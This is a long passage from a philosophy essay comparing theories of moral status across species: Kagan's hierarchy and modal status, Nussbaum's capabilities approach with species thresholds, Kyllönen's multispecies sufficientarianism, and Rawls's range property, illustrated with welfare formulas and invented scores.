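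This leaves Kagan with a dilemma. If people are right to discount natural inequalities, a unitarian can discount them too, and the gap between mice and people is no longer a problem for equal status. If people are wrong to discount them, their intuitions about elves are mistaken, and their intuition about mice is probably no more reliable. Kagan already believes that people care too little about animals, so he has another reason to distrust their intuition about mice.

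If natural disadvantages gave rise to no claims, as the first option says, prioritarianism would lose its best-known example. Nagel's second child has a painful disability, and most people who would move to the city for that child's sake would do so whether nature or another person had caused the disability. Some egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, would accept the first option because they care about oppression and social hierarchy, not differences in natural good fortune. But their view does not give priority to those with low welfare. A prioritarian is better off taking the second option and saying that the mouse's claim is real, even if that seems odd.

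Kagan could reply that humans, elves, mice and sharks are all above their own sufficiency thresholds. Crummett objects that this reply would rest Kagan's argument on a much more controversial principle than the claim that distribution matters in some way. The thresholds would also have to match each species' lifespan suspiciously well. Elves would think that an elf who died at 80 had been denied a decent life, but humans don't usually think this of a human who dies at 80. If the threshold depends on mental capacities, as Kagan says, at most one of these judgments can be right.

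Relative welfare offers a solution that Crummett does not consider. If capacity includes lifespan, a human who dies at 80 has had most of a human life, while an elf who dies at 80 has had only a small part of an elf's. Both judgments can then be right, and neither elves nor sharks have to compensate anyone for living longer. Measuring welfare this way also removes the contented mouse's claim to priority without ignoring natural disadvantages. But the elven philosopher would then be partly right. If a human and an elf had the same lifetime welfare, an extra unit of welfare would count for more if it went to the elf, simply because elves can live longer.

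## Moral status that rises with mental capacity

If a person and a dog each have 80% of the welfare they are capable of, the capacity-relative formula gives about the same weight to an equally painful toothache in each. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan argues that the person's toothache matters more because people have a higher moral status than dogs.

### Who counts at all

Kagan holds that either agency or sentience is enough for moral standing, so a being might have standing without feeling anything. He defines agency broadly, as having preferences and acting on them. On this view, the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* would have standing, and turning it off forever would wrong it. A being that could experience the colour blue but had no pleasures, pains or preferences would not have standing.

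Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, hold that only beings with feelings can have moral standing. Kagan understands a desire as a disposition to act in ways that, given one's beliefs, tend to bring something about. They object that a thermostat might then want the room to be warm. Kagan told them he could require a more complex way of representing the world than a thermostat has. They see no principled place to draw that line, and they think caring about something, in the morally relevant sense, involves feeling something.

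If only sentience gives a being standing, Kagan has to explain why agency should affect its status. But a feature can raise status without conferring standing, and potential already works this way on Kagan's view. Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that, on this view, a being with no actual sentience or agency has no standing, whatever it may later become. Potential only raises the status of a being that already has standing.

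### What raises a being's status

Kagan bases status on the features of individuals, not of species, so "a dog's status" is shorthand for the status of a typical dog. Sebo's review lists four features, including capacity for welfare and capacity for agency. Kagan thinks it makes little difference which of these two we use, especially on theories of welfare that count more than pleasure and pain, because the same mental capacities contribute to both.

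The third factor is potential. A baby cannot read novels but will probably be able to later, which raises its status now. The fourth is *modal status*, which depends on what a being could have been. A man who suffered severe brain damage in a car accident ten years ago would have an ordinary adult's capacities today if he had avoided the accident. Kagan thinks this gives him a higher status than an animal with the same actual capacities.

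Modal status comes in degrees. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, gives the example of his dog Fido, who could have been a person if scientists had invented a gene therapy that gave dogs advanced minds. The world would have to be so different for this to happen that the possibility hardly raises Fido's status. Kagan counts only possibilities of having greater capacities, so if a genetic fluke gave a dog the mind of a person, its status would not be lower because it could easily have been an ordinary dog.

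### Two places for status in the formula

The simplest formula that Kagan considers multiplies a being's welfare by its status. If a human's status is 1 and a dog's is 0.2, then in the three-being case the human's gain of 4 counts as 4, and the dog's gain of 4 counts as 0.8.

Status can also affect who counts as worse off, since Kagan gives animals weaker distributive claims than people. In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of his book, he leaves the details open and points out problems for the version that modifies prioritarianism. One simple adjustment is to divide welfare by status. The dog's welfare of 16, divided by its status of 0.2, then corresponds to 80 for a human, so the human at 60 is worse off.

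To make this adjustment without also changing the size of a benefit, we can use

V = Σ s × g(w/s)

This gives the same ranking as the capacity-relative formula, because 0.2 is also the dog's capacity as a share of the human's. Someone who wants status to affect both the level and the value of welfare can multiply by s again. The table shows the results when g is the square root.

| Where status enters | Dog's 4 units | Human's 4 units | Human gain that would match the dog's 4 |
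|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.472 | 0.254 | 7.5 |
| Multiplier only | 0.094 | 0.254 | 1.5 |
| Level only | 0.211 | 0.254 | 3.3 |
| Both | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.7 |

All three hierarchical versions put the human first, though the multiplier on its own would not do so if the priority for the worse off were much stronger. Only the multiplier makes a dog's pain less bad in itself, so it needs a separate argument.

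### Equally painful toothaches

Kagan argues for the multiplier with an example adapted from the philosopher Jean Kazez. A person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and Kagan judges it more important to relieve the person's.

Lloyd agrees about whom to help but denies that the person and the mouse have the same amount at stake. A toothache makes it hard for a person to work, learn or enjoy the company of friends, whereas a mouse has fewer such activities to lose. He suggests a different example, in which a person and a dog stub their toes. Their pains are equal, brief, unexpected and immediately forgotten, and the person wasn't doing anything in particular. Lloyd thinks these pains matter equally.

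When Lloyd first described this case to him, Kagan agreed. He later wrote that he was inclined to think the human's pain counts for more, though less confidently than in the toothache case. That is roughly what we would expect if the toothache judgment partly reflects the other things a toothache prevents people from doing. Lloyd admits that the difference could also be explained by status mattering little for minor harms and much more for serious ones. Carruthers's dungeon case is harder for Lloyd, because the torture is severe and Carruthers stipulates that the human and the animals suffer equally.

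### Rights that vary in strength

Kagan thinks believers in rights should accept hierarchy too. A castaway who can survive only by killing fish would have to starve if nothing could override a fish's right to life. If a large enough benefit could override that right, but the right were as strong as a person's, he would probably still have to starve, since few people think it permissible to kill one person to save another.

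A unitarian could reply that the fish loses so little by dying that saving a person is enough to override its right. Kagan answers that thresholds don't work this way among people. Someone with a month to live has much less to lose than someone with decades, but most people still wouldn't let surgeons kill him for his organs.

Kagan objects to giving rights only to people, because the abilities that plausibly ground rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and many animals have them to some extent. He prefers a view on which animals have weaker rights than people, including a right to defence against attackers. Lloyd describes one version, on which inflicting a given amount of pain is permissible only if it produces at least m times as much pleasure, where m is proportional to the victim's status. If m were 50 for a human, it would be 10 for a dog with a status of 0.2.

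But the same status may not fit common beliefs about killing. Suppose a surgeon may kill one person only if this saves at least 1,000 people. If dogs have a status of 0.2, a vet may then kill one dog only if this saves at least 200 dogs. Anyone who thinks saving five dogs is enough to justify killing one would have to lower a dog's status to 0.005, or use one scale for rights and another for the value of welfare.

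### A few levels instead of a continuous scale

Ranking beings by their capacities may seem elitist. Kagan answers that every moral theory makes distinctions, and the question is which ones are legitimate. Hierarchy also implies that beings with much greater capacities than people would have a higher status. Kagan accepts this and adds that such beings would still have strong duties to people. Anyone who thinks it fair to count a dog's pain at a fifth of her own should, for consistency, accept that a being as far above her as she is above the dog may count her pain at a fifth of its own.

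A ranking among people is harder to accept. If status rises smoothly with capacity, someone with a poor memory may count for slightly less than someone with a good one. Kagan considers replying that such differences are too small to matter in practice, but he concedes that most people would reject any difference in status between ordinary adults.

Kagan's preferred solution is *practical realism*, the view that the moral facts depend partly on what moral agents can realistically know and be motivated to do. People could not reliably apply a scale with thousands of grades, so status has only a few levels, perhaps four to six. There might be one level for persons, one for near-persons and another for highly intelligent animals that are not persons. Ordinary adults differ in their capacities but are all on the same level. Kagan calls this view *limited hierarchy*.

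Ouyang compares the view that there are only a few levels of moral status to a kind of rule consequentialism. On that theory, the correct moral rules are the ones that work best for agents with human limitations, and they don't approximate a more precise set of rules. The few levels of status are likewise supposed to be literally true, not a convenient approximation. According to Sebo, Kagan thinks some moral theories support this interpretation and others make the levels a useful fiction.

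Ouyang objects that the literal interpretation makes status relative to whoever is judging. He imagines aliens who can distinguish more than 100,000 levels. Luka and Peter are ordinary humans, but Peter has slightly greater capacities. On the human scale both have a status of 1, but on the alien scale Peter's is 1.1. A doctor can save only one of them. Before status is factored in, the rest of Luka's life is worth 1.05 and the rest of Peter's is worth 1. The doctor should save Luka on the human scale, by 1.05 to 1, and Peter on the alien scale, by 1.1 to 1.05. Practical realism implies that both scales are correct.

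A reviewer of Ouyang's paper suggested that a rule consequentialist could accept this, because different communities may need different rules. On this view, a human doctor should save Luka and an alien doctor should save Peter, so neither doctor has contradictory instructions. Ouyang thinks this counts against rule consequentialism.

Even if the reviewer's answer is consistent, it gives human equality a weak basis. Ordinary adults would be equal only because people are bad at tracking the differences between them, and they might stop being equal if future humans got better at tracking those differences. The answer also fits badly with Kagan's claim that an individual's status depends on its own features, since status would then depend partly on the abilities of others.

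### Counting the same capacities twice

On Kagan's view, mental capacities affect both how much welfare a being has to lose and how much each unit of that welfare counts. The philosopher Nicolas Delon calls this double counting. He makes the same objection to "status-adjusted welfare", which *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* defines as welfare weighted by moral status.

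Delon allows that moral status can come in degrees. He thinks a being's moral status consists in how moral agents ought to treat it, a view he also finds to some extent in David DeGrazia's work. Beings with more, stronger or more complex interests give people stronger reasons to protect them, and in that sense have a higher status, but equal interests still count equally. On this account, a degree of status summarises the reasons a being's interests already provide, whereas Kagan's multiplier adds to them.

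A theory can reasonably count the same fact twice if it has a different reason each time. A prioritarian may count a person's poverty twice in favor of giving her money, because the money will increase her welfare more and because an increase in welfare matters more for someone who has less. Kagan likewise needs a reason for the multiplier beyond the fact that humans have more to lose.

Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that mental capacities matter to moral status apart from their effect on welfare. They imagine a villain who forces someone to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. The human's ability to appreciate fine art does not affect how much welfare is at stake here, and they cannot see why else it should matter. Delon acknowledges that rationality or autonomy might be valuable in itself, even when it does not make a life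 go better. He finds this coherent but implausible, because he doesn't see why a property that has nothing to do with what can harm or benefit a being should affect how to treat that being.

Agency may be a better reason, because an agent has a will that deserves respect. But respect for someone's will is mainly a reason not to interfere with their plans or choices, so it supports stronger rights for people more directly than it supports the claim that their toothaches are worse. Lloyd also thinks hierarchy is easier to defend for rights than for the value of welfare, since philosophers often base rights on people's ability to make and follow plans for their own lives.

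### Severe cognitive impairment

Kagan relies on modal status to answer the argument from species overlap. But Elmore (2022) points out in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* that, on this view, people with severe cognitive impairments would still count for less than ordinary adults.

Lloyd argues that any hierarchy of moral status faces a dilemma. If it relies on actual capacities, it gives people with severe impairments a much lower status than other people, which he finds unacceptable. If it relies on something else, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. He thinks basing status on what is normal for a species has the second problem and also gives the wrong results. Suppose gene editing divided humanity into two species and, by coincidence, every child in the next generation of the first species were born with a severe cognitive impairment, while only a few children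 in the second were. If status followed the species norm, the impaired members of the first species would have a lower status than equally impaired members of the second.

Kagan's view avoids this result because all of these children could easily have been persons. But it requires that someone born with a genetic condition could have been born without it and still have been the same individual, which some philosophers deny. Even if this is possible, Kagan still has to explain why the fact that someone could have been a person should raise their status.

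Lloyd thinks the most promising explanation is that bad luck should not be able to take away most of a person's moral status. But he denies that how unlucky people are, in the sense that matters morally, depends on how easily things could have gone better for them. For example, two children may be equally poor, one because the parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and the other because the family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich but does not have a stronger claim to help.

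He also describes a treatment that makes puppies somewhat more intelligent. In a world where most puppies receive it, Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. On Kagan's view, Rover has a higher status than an identical dog in a world without the treatment, even though the only difference is what vets have done to other dogs. The view also treats good and bad luck differently. A dog born with a person's mind keeps the higher status that its good luck brings, but bad luck is not supposed to lower anyone's status drastically.

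These examples undermine the explanation based on luck, but they do not rule out another explanation. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suggested that most people already accept modal personism, but he was not confident that it "can be adequately defended".

Lloyd prefers unitarianism, which makes moral standing depend on a property that a being either has or lacks, such as sentience. This view also has uncomfortable results. If people without impairments usually have more welfare at stake, a unitarian who maximises welfare will often help them first. Lloyd finds this much easier to accept than the view that an impaired person's equally strong interests matter less.

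### Whether the intuitions are reliable

Much of Kagan's argument depends on judgments about simple cases, such as a choice between a person and a mouse. Sebo thinks these judgments are unreliable because people underestimate what animals can feel and do, and attribute an animal's limitations to its nature when its living conditions may be responsible. People are also biased towards their own species, and they know that giving animals a higher status would require them to change most of how they live. They may also have good reasons to help humans first that are unrelated to status, such as knowing better how to help humans.

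Kagan could adjust for bias by rounding up the status of animals. Sebo replies that people would rely on the same biased intuitions to decide how far to round up. He would give less weight to judgments about cases and more to general principles such as equal consideration.

Ouyang similarly criticizes the judgment behind the argument from distribution, that a duty to spend most of society's resources on animals would be absurd. An emperor in ancient China would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to his subjects. Following Elizabeth Anderson, Ouyang argues that power reduces people's compassion and leads them to confuse what benefits them with what is right. Powerless people can correct this bias through petitions, boycotts and revolutions, but animals cannot hold anyone to account. He claims that the judgment is poor evidence against equal status, but he does not claim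 that people must redistribute so much.

Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that equal status would demand as much of people as Kagan thinks. They argue that expensive cheese might disturb a mouse's habitat, that people can do little to lengthen its life, and that a mouse cannot tell anyone what would help. They also note that Kagan's first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended consequentialism against the charge that it demands too much, which makes it awkward for him to use the same charge against unitarians. Crummett reads Kagan's objection as not depending on how much people would have to do. Read that way, it relies on another intuition of the kind that Sebo and Ouyang distrust. Delon remarks that Kagan's reasoning sometimes sounds as if he is simply dismissing the idea of helping rats.

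Elmore defends Kagan, arguing that the prevalence of speciesist bias does not show that Kagan failed to overcome it, especially since Kagan condemns the way people treat animals. This does not fully answer Sebo, because Kagan's argument depends on readers sharing his judgments, and they may not have reflected as carefully. Elmore's better point is that animal ethicists could also have absorbed assumptions from their own field, where unitarianism is common. He adds that hierarchy may help animals in practice, because it is closer to common sense and more people might accept it. That would be a reason to promote the view, but not evidence that it is true.

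Kagan's theory also ranks animals relative to one another, which allows a fairer test of these intuitions. Suppose a vet can relieve either a chimpanzee's pain or a mouse's, and the pains are equally strong and equally brief. People have little to gain from either answer, so the bias Ouyang describes should have less influence. If they still judged the chimpanzee's pain to be worse, this would support hierarchy better than their judgments about people and mice do. It would not be conclusive, because chimpanzees resemble humans more than mice do, and people may find it easier to imagine what a chimpanzee feels.

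## Capabilities and species-specific thresholds of flourishing

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum start from what a being is able to do and be, rather than how much welfare it has. A hen could never have as much welfare as an ordinary person, yet on Nussbaum's view a caged hen can have a stronger claim to help than a person who already lives well.

### From Sen's question to Nussbaum's list

In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Sen rejected two popular measures of equality, income and happiness. Someone who cannot walk needs more money to get about, so on the same income as other people she may still be much less able to do so. She may also be cheerful by temperament, so comparing people's happiness could make her appear to need no help. Sen proposed comparing basic capabilities instead, such as the ability to move about, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community.

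A being can have a capability without using it. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well nourished.

Nussbaum turned this way of comparing people into a theory of justice. She points out in *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, a 2025 reply to several critics, that Sen has always refused to list the most important capabilities. Her own list has ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), she writes that people are entitled to a minimum of each central good, and that humanity as a whole has a duty to secure it, even before anyone has worked out who must do what.

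### A threshold for each kind of animal

*Frontiers of Justice* (2006) extended the approach to animals, and *Justice for Animals* (2023) developed it at book length. Nussbaum's essay *The Moral Status of Animals* (2006), based on the first book, starts from an Indian court ruling that circus animals in cramped cages were entitled to a "dignified existence". She admits that it is hard to say exactly what dignity means for an animal, but thinks it clearly rules out such cages. Her basic intuition is that it is a waste and a tragedy when a creature has an innate ability to do something valuable and never gets the chance.

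Each sentient animal is therefore entitled to live its own form of life. In *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, an interview in The New Republic, Nussbaum says that an animal receives minimal justice if it is above a reasonable threshold for the central capabilities of its kind. These capabilities fall under much the same general headings for humans and other animals, but the details differ. For example, humans and elephants both need company, but an elephant needs the company of a herd led by females.

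Nussbaum denies that there is a natural ranking of forms of life and requires only sentience for moral standing. On her view, mental capacities matter because they affect what can harm a being. For example, denying a rabbit the vote does not harm it. In the general formula, a being's capacities determine which entitlements it has but do not change the multiplier s.

### A caged hen and a free human

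Suppose a hen's welfare can realistically reach 10 at most on the common scale, and a caged hen is at 2. A fixed budget could pay either to move her to an aviary, raising her to 4, or to raise the human's welfare in the three-being case from 60 to 64. The table gives invented scores for four capabilities, where 1 is enough for a decent life for a member of the being's species.

| Capability | Caged hen | Human |
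|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Movement and play | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Company of her or his own kind | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Control over surroundings | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A total utilitarian would help the human, who would gain 4 units, while the hen would gain 2. So would someone using the capacity-relative formula with the square root, since the human's gain is then worth 2.54 and the hen's 1.85. On the capabilities approach, the hen comes first because she falls short in all four areas, while the human has everything that justice guarantees him, although giving him more would still be kind.

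No single multiplier for hens would reproduce this result in general. If better veterinary care raised the hen's health score to 3.3, her average score would be 1, but she still could not walk around or spread her wings. Each claim also ends once the hen reaches its threshold, so an improvement that is urgent for a caged hen may not be a matter of justice for a hen that already has a good yard.

The hen's claim also holds no matter how much people would gain from ignoring it. Nussbaum objects that utilitarians could permit the misery of some animals if enough people enjoyed eating them. The claim holds even if the hen doesn't suffer from what she lacks. Nussbaum doubts that animals raised in small cages can dream of free movement, but she thinks even a comfortable immobility would be wrong for a horse, an elephant or a gorilla.

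Jon Mandle, in *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006), doubts that this adds anything. He asks whether it helps to say that a caged animal in pain also lacks the chance to exercise a good capacity, as opposed to a merely natural one. For most farmed animals it probably makes little practical difference, because hedonists already have strong reasons to open the cages. Hedonism and the capabilities approach differ when the animal is content. A hedonist could leave a contented gorilla in a small cage unless more freedom would make it happier, so the case for capabilities depends on whether that gorilla still lacks something that is good for it.

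### Having enough

A threshold of this kind makes Nussbaum's view closely related to *sufficientarianism*, the family of views on which it is especially important that everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic statement in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have less than others. In 2003, Roger Crisp proposed that people below a threshold have priority because an impartial spectator would feel compassion for them. On his view, benefits below the threshold matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are, and the larger the benefits are. Above the threshold, the worse off have no priority, so a rich person has no stronger claim to fine wine than a very rich one.

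Timmer defends a more general definition in *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021). Roughly, thresholds divide a scale into ranges, and benefits in a lower range take priority over benefits in a higher one. The definition leaves open whether benefits above the highest threshold have any value and where a threshold should be. Critics often complain that any choice of threshold is arbitrary.

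A single threshold for all species would bring back the problem of the contented mouse. Suppose instead that the threshold for each species is half of the best welfare its members can realistically have. The human in the three-being case then needs 50 and has 60, and the dog needs 10 and has 16, so neither has a claim. If the threshold were 70% of the best welfare, the human would need 70 and the dog 14, so only the human would have a claim. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the approach supports helping either of them and, if so, which one.

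### Kyllönen's two levels

Most sufficientarians have written about people. Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, extends the view to populations of many species. A life above its threshold adds no value on his account, and a life below it has negative value, which is greater the further the life falls short. In its simplest form this is

V = Σ min(0, w − t)

where t is the threshold for a being of that kind. The first of Kyllönen's two thresholds is this one for individuals, which depends on what it is for members of the species to flourish.

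The second threshold is for populations. Conservation biologists often count a population as viable if it has more than a 95% chance of surviving for 100 years. Kyllönen instead asks whether it is large enough for its members to flourish, which for many species requires mates and companions. If a predator kills a gazelle in a healthy herd, the only loss he counts is that gazelle's own shortfall. If the herd is too small, the gazelle's death also makes it harder for the others to find a mate and endangers the flourishing of later generations. In his view, the population matters because of its members, so once the herd is large enough, extra gazelles add no value.

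Nussbaum holds that justice concerns individual creatures and that the survival of a species is not itself a matter of justice. She would object to killing elephants for their tusks because it harms the elephants killed. Kyllönen can add that the survivors may lose companions they need, which gives the capabilities approach a reason to care about rare species.

But he measures an individual's shortfall in absolute units, following Kagan. If the threshold stays at half of the best realistic welfare, a human at 40 falls short by 10 and the caged hen at 2 by only 3. Even a hen at 0 would fall short by only 5, so her claim would be smaller than that of a human moderately below the human threshold. If we measured shortfalls as a share of the threshold, the caged hen's would be 60% and the human's 20%. Kyllönen welcomes the absolute measure because it prevents the early deaths of huge numbers of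 insects from dominating every decision. But it also means that capacity for welfare again determines how strong a claim can be, which Nussbaum's talk of each form of life deserving respect was supposed to avoid.

### Two lizards and billions of happy people

Robert Huseby (2012) discusses two objections to sufficientarian views about populations, and Kyllönen restates both with animals. In the first, which Huseby calls the *Indifference Objection*, we compare billions of people whose lives are full of joy with two lizards basking happily in the sun. Nobody in either population is below the relevant threshold, so on these views both populations have the same value. In the second, the *Lexicality Objection*, one of the billions falls just below the human threshold. The two lizards are then the better population, because one person's slight shortfall outweighs all the joy of the others.

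Huseby replies that every view about populations has implausible results, and that adding up welfare without weighting it has worse ones. It leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and to what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one example, a large population of people have excellent lives, while in a far larger population of elephants, most have lives barely worth living and many are in misery. If there are enough elephants, their total welfare is greater, so a total utilitarian must rank their population above the people's. A sufficientarian ranks it below, because nearly all the elephants fall below the threshold for a sufficiently good life.

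Kyllönen adds that in practice the lizards' ranking is a reason to help the one person who doesn't have enough, not to replace humanity with lizards. A sufficientarian can also care about other things, such as the value of a species, and two real lizards would probably have too few companions or mates for their descendants to flourish.

Huseby's comparison may show that his view is no worse than total utilitarianism, but it doesn't make indifference more plausible. His axiology also implies that an empty world would be better than one containing billions of joyful people and a single person just below the threshold, because the highest possible value of V is 0 and an empty world reaches it. Talk of helping the one person doesn't remove this implication. Adding other values could avoid it, but then those values, not sufficiency, explain why the joyful world is better.

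These objections matter less for Nussbaum, because she offers a theory of what justice requires for existing creatures, not a ranking of all possible worlds. She can say that joy above the threshold is good but that others don't have to provide it. A milder version of the Lexicality Objection still applies to her. If every capability is an entitlement, a government might have to spend an enormous amount bringing one creature up to a threshold before it could do anything for those who already have enough. Crisp's principle would make an exception for trivial benefits, but not for large and expensive ones.

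### Judging an individual by its species

Nussbaum uses the species norm as a benchmark for deciding whether a creature has decent opportunities. Many utilitarians and James Rachels think that only an individual's own capacities matter, an assumption shared by the argument from species overlap. Nussbaum replies that a child with a mental disability has lost forms of friendship, family life and political life that she could otherwise have had, while a chimpanzee with similar abilities may lack nothing that a chimpanzee needs. Because the child, in effect, "can flourish only as human", Nussbaum thinks society should spend a great deal on her education and health. She considers teaching a chimpanzee sign language interesting but not a matter of justice.

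This explains why the child should get help, and it does not give her a higher moral status than the chimpanzee. But the explanation may not require a species norm. The child lives among people, and she will be excluded from much of their life unless they make an effort to include her. That would be a reason to help her even if she belonged to another species.

The species norm has worse results for an individual with greater capacities than the rest of its kind. Good food, walks and company meet the norm for dogs, but a dog that could think and plan as well as an ordinary person might also need books and some say in how it lives. One could set the threshold by individual capacities instead. Kyllönen allows for this, treating species as a reliable proxy for the capacities that matter. But this would lower the threshold for the disabled child, who might then count as having enough without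 the help Nussbaum thinks she deserves.

It is also not obvious where the norm comes from. Nussbaum does not think everything natural is good, since she leaves cruelty off her list even though people are naturally capable of it. The norm is therefore a guide only after someone has evaluated it. Suppose breeders produced hens with no urge to walk about. A small cage may be enough for them by the norm for the new breed, but by their ancestors' norm they are missing something they will never want. To choose between these answers, we need to know why movement is good for a hen, and we can't learn that from the fact that most hens move about.

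### Predators and prey

If every sentient animal is entitled to life and health, as Nussbaum's capabilities approach holds, a gazelle seems entitled to protection from tigers, and a tiger to the chance to hunt. Most conservationists would be appalled at the idea of protecting wild prey from predators. Kyllönen lists six critics who have attacked Nussbaum's approach over this implication.

In 2006, Nussbaum argued that a tiger's capability to kill small animals has no value in itself, but that its capability to exercise its predatory nature may matter if the tiger would otherwise suffer from frustration. The Bronx Zoo gives its tiger a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance simulate a gazelle's, and this seems to satisfy the tiger. Nussbaum recommends such substitutes wherever predators live under human control.

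The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, a critical review of the 2023 book, reports that Nussbaum would ideally replace wild tigers' prey with laboratory-grown or humanely killed meat and encourage the tigers to develop other habits. She regards it as tragic that people do not yet know how to manage such a change. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* draws the similar implication that letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness is in principle as unjust as letting a child die of one.

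The political theorist David Schlosberg avoids this conclusion by counting being eaten as part of a gazelle's flourishing, since gazelles depend on an ecosystem in which some animals are food for others. Elizabeth Cripps replies that predators may keep gazelles healthy as a species, but a painful death does not benefit the gazelle that the tiger catches. Her reply seems right for any theory on which the individual is what matters.

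Kyllönen would protect prey only if doing so reduced the expected shortfalls of all the affected animals, including predators and whatever depends on them. He thinks it usually wouldn't, except perhaps when the prey species is close to extinction. His answer is more cautious than Nussbaum's ideal, but it also rests on current ignorance about ecosystems. If ecologists learned to feed tigers without harming anything else, he would have the same reason to stop them from hunting.

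OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, another critical review, raises a deeper problem for the capabilities approach, which was attractive because it condemned practices that prevent animals from living as their species typically does. If people may train lions not to hunt, it is harder to distinguish an unjust intrusion from a change an animal should adapt to. Nussbaum can answer that killing was never among the valuable capabilities. But stalking, chasing and defending a territory may be, and a ball on a rope replaces only a small part of them.

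### When entitlements conflict

Two creatures that fall below their thresholds both have claims, but the thresholds alone don't determine whom to help first if we cannot meet both. Suppose the threshold for dogs is 10, and a shelter can either raise three dogs from 9 to 10 or raise one from 2 to 8. The first choice brings three dogs up to the threshold and the second brings none, but the second reduces the total shortfall by 6 units instead of 3. A sufficientarian could defend either choice. To compare dogs with humans, we would also have to decide whether to measure shortfalls in absolute units or as shares of each species' threshold. And if there are several capabilities that do not substitute for one another, there may be no single measure of even one dog's shortfall.

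Nussbaum discusses a real conflict of this kind over food. She thinks a vegan diet could damage the health of people who have high protein needs and find beans and lentils hard to digest. Drawing on Hegel, she answers that a tragic choice should stimulate people to change the world so that nobody faces it again (quoted in Milburn 2025, *Let Them Eat Hake?*). She thinks society should look for a way to satisfy both claims rather than deny either.

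Milburn accepts Nussbaum's method but thinks she applies it badly. She recommends fish and free-range eggs during the transition to a just food system, although she calls current egg production unacceptable. He instead suggests plant-based and cultivated meat, animals that are not sentient, and farms that neither slaughter animals nor break up their families. In her *Response to Alasdair Cochrane*, Nussbaum welcomes the ideas about food technology and humane farming but says that Milburn has overlooked her argument about fish. She holds that death harms a creature only if it interrupts projects that extend over time. She believes that fish live in the moment and that a painless death after a decent life therefore does not harm them, but she admits she could be wrong.

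If she is right, killing fish humanely creates no conflict, because a fish has no claim to go on living. On her view, then, mental capacities can affect even the most basic entitlement on her list. But where claims do conflict, Hegel's advice only reduces the number of such choices in future. A shelter that can afford only one operation today still needs a rule for choosing, and it will have to take one from a theory that weighs claims.

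### How critics received the 2023 book

Several reviewers accept the aim of Nussbaum's *Justice for Animals* but disagree about how far it goes. Jamieson (2023) welcomes the book in *The right to strive in a changing world* and explains that its "imperfect rights" are rights against humanity acting collectively, which Nussbaum wants courts to enforce. OpenGlobalRights' *The radical implications of justice for animals* agrees that justice extends to wild animals and many invertebrates, and argues for taking these claims further.

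Cochrane (2025), in *Justice, Democracy and the Political Turn in Animal Ethics*, calls Nussbaum's book a compelling restatement of the capabilities approach but finds it incomplete. He thinks it concentrates on courts and does not settle which animals are members of a political community or who should represent them when governments make policy. Nussbaum replies that all sentient animals, including wild ones, have rights that the law must enforce and are in that sense citizens of the world. In her view, each species has a "virtual constitution" made up of its capabilities. She leaves the choice of political institutions largely open because hers is a theory of goals.

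Crary and Gruen (2025), in *Can Applied Ethics Lead to Justice for Animals?*, are glad that a philosopher as prominent as Nussbaum has taken up the cause, but they object to her method. They think she extends a ready-made theory to animals and assumes that the world's economic structures need only reform, when capitalism itself treats animals as resources to use up. Nussbaum answers that she had to change the theory a great deal to cover animals and that she calls the laws of every nation grossly unjust. Her answer rebuts the charge of complacency but doesn't address their other complaint, that a list of what animals deserve doesn't explain why people keep treating them so badly.

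## Equal status above a cutoff of capacity

Nussbaum does not rank animals by their mental capacities. Many other philosophers think that people have a higher moral status than hens because people can reason, and that all people have the same status, however well they reason. These beliefs are hard to combine, because if the ability to reason gives people a higher status than hens, one would expect people who reason better to have a higher status than other people.

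### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested a way to combine equal status with unequal capacities. He described a *range property* as one that everything within a certain range has equally, even though the underlying quantity varies. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the edge. Rawls thought that moral personality is a range property. A being is a moral person if its capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good reach a certain minimum, and all moral persons have a claim to equal justice. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, gives the example of residence in a country, where someone who lives near the border is as much a resident as someone who lives in the middle.

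In the general formula, s is then constant above the cutoff. Below the cutoff, s can either be the same lower value for every being or rise with capacity.

The circle shows that such a view is coherent, but not that it is justified. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares it to a theory on which height determines moral status and all beings over six feet tall share the highest status. If being taller is better, a defender of that theory would have to explain why someone well over six feet doesn't count for more than someone barely over it. Arneson points out that Rawls does not say where the minimum for moral personality lies, and he thinks Rawls gives no plausible reason to ignore differences above it.

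### Opacity respect

Ian Carter bases equal status above the cutoff on respect. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting people requires treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), he explains that this *opacity respect* means not acting on assessments of people's basic capacities for agency, as long as those capacities are above a minimum. A government that tested adults' powers of judgment and gave extra votes to the top scorers would presumably violate it, even if the tests were accurate. Carter thinks there are moral reasons to attend only to the fact that people's capacities are above the minimum, even though those capacities differ.

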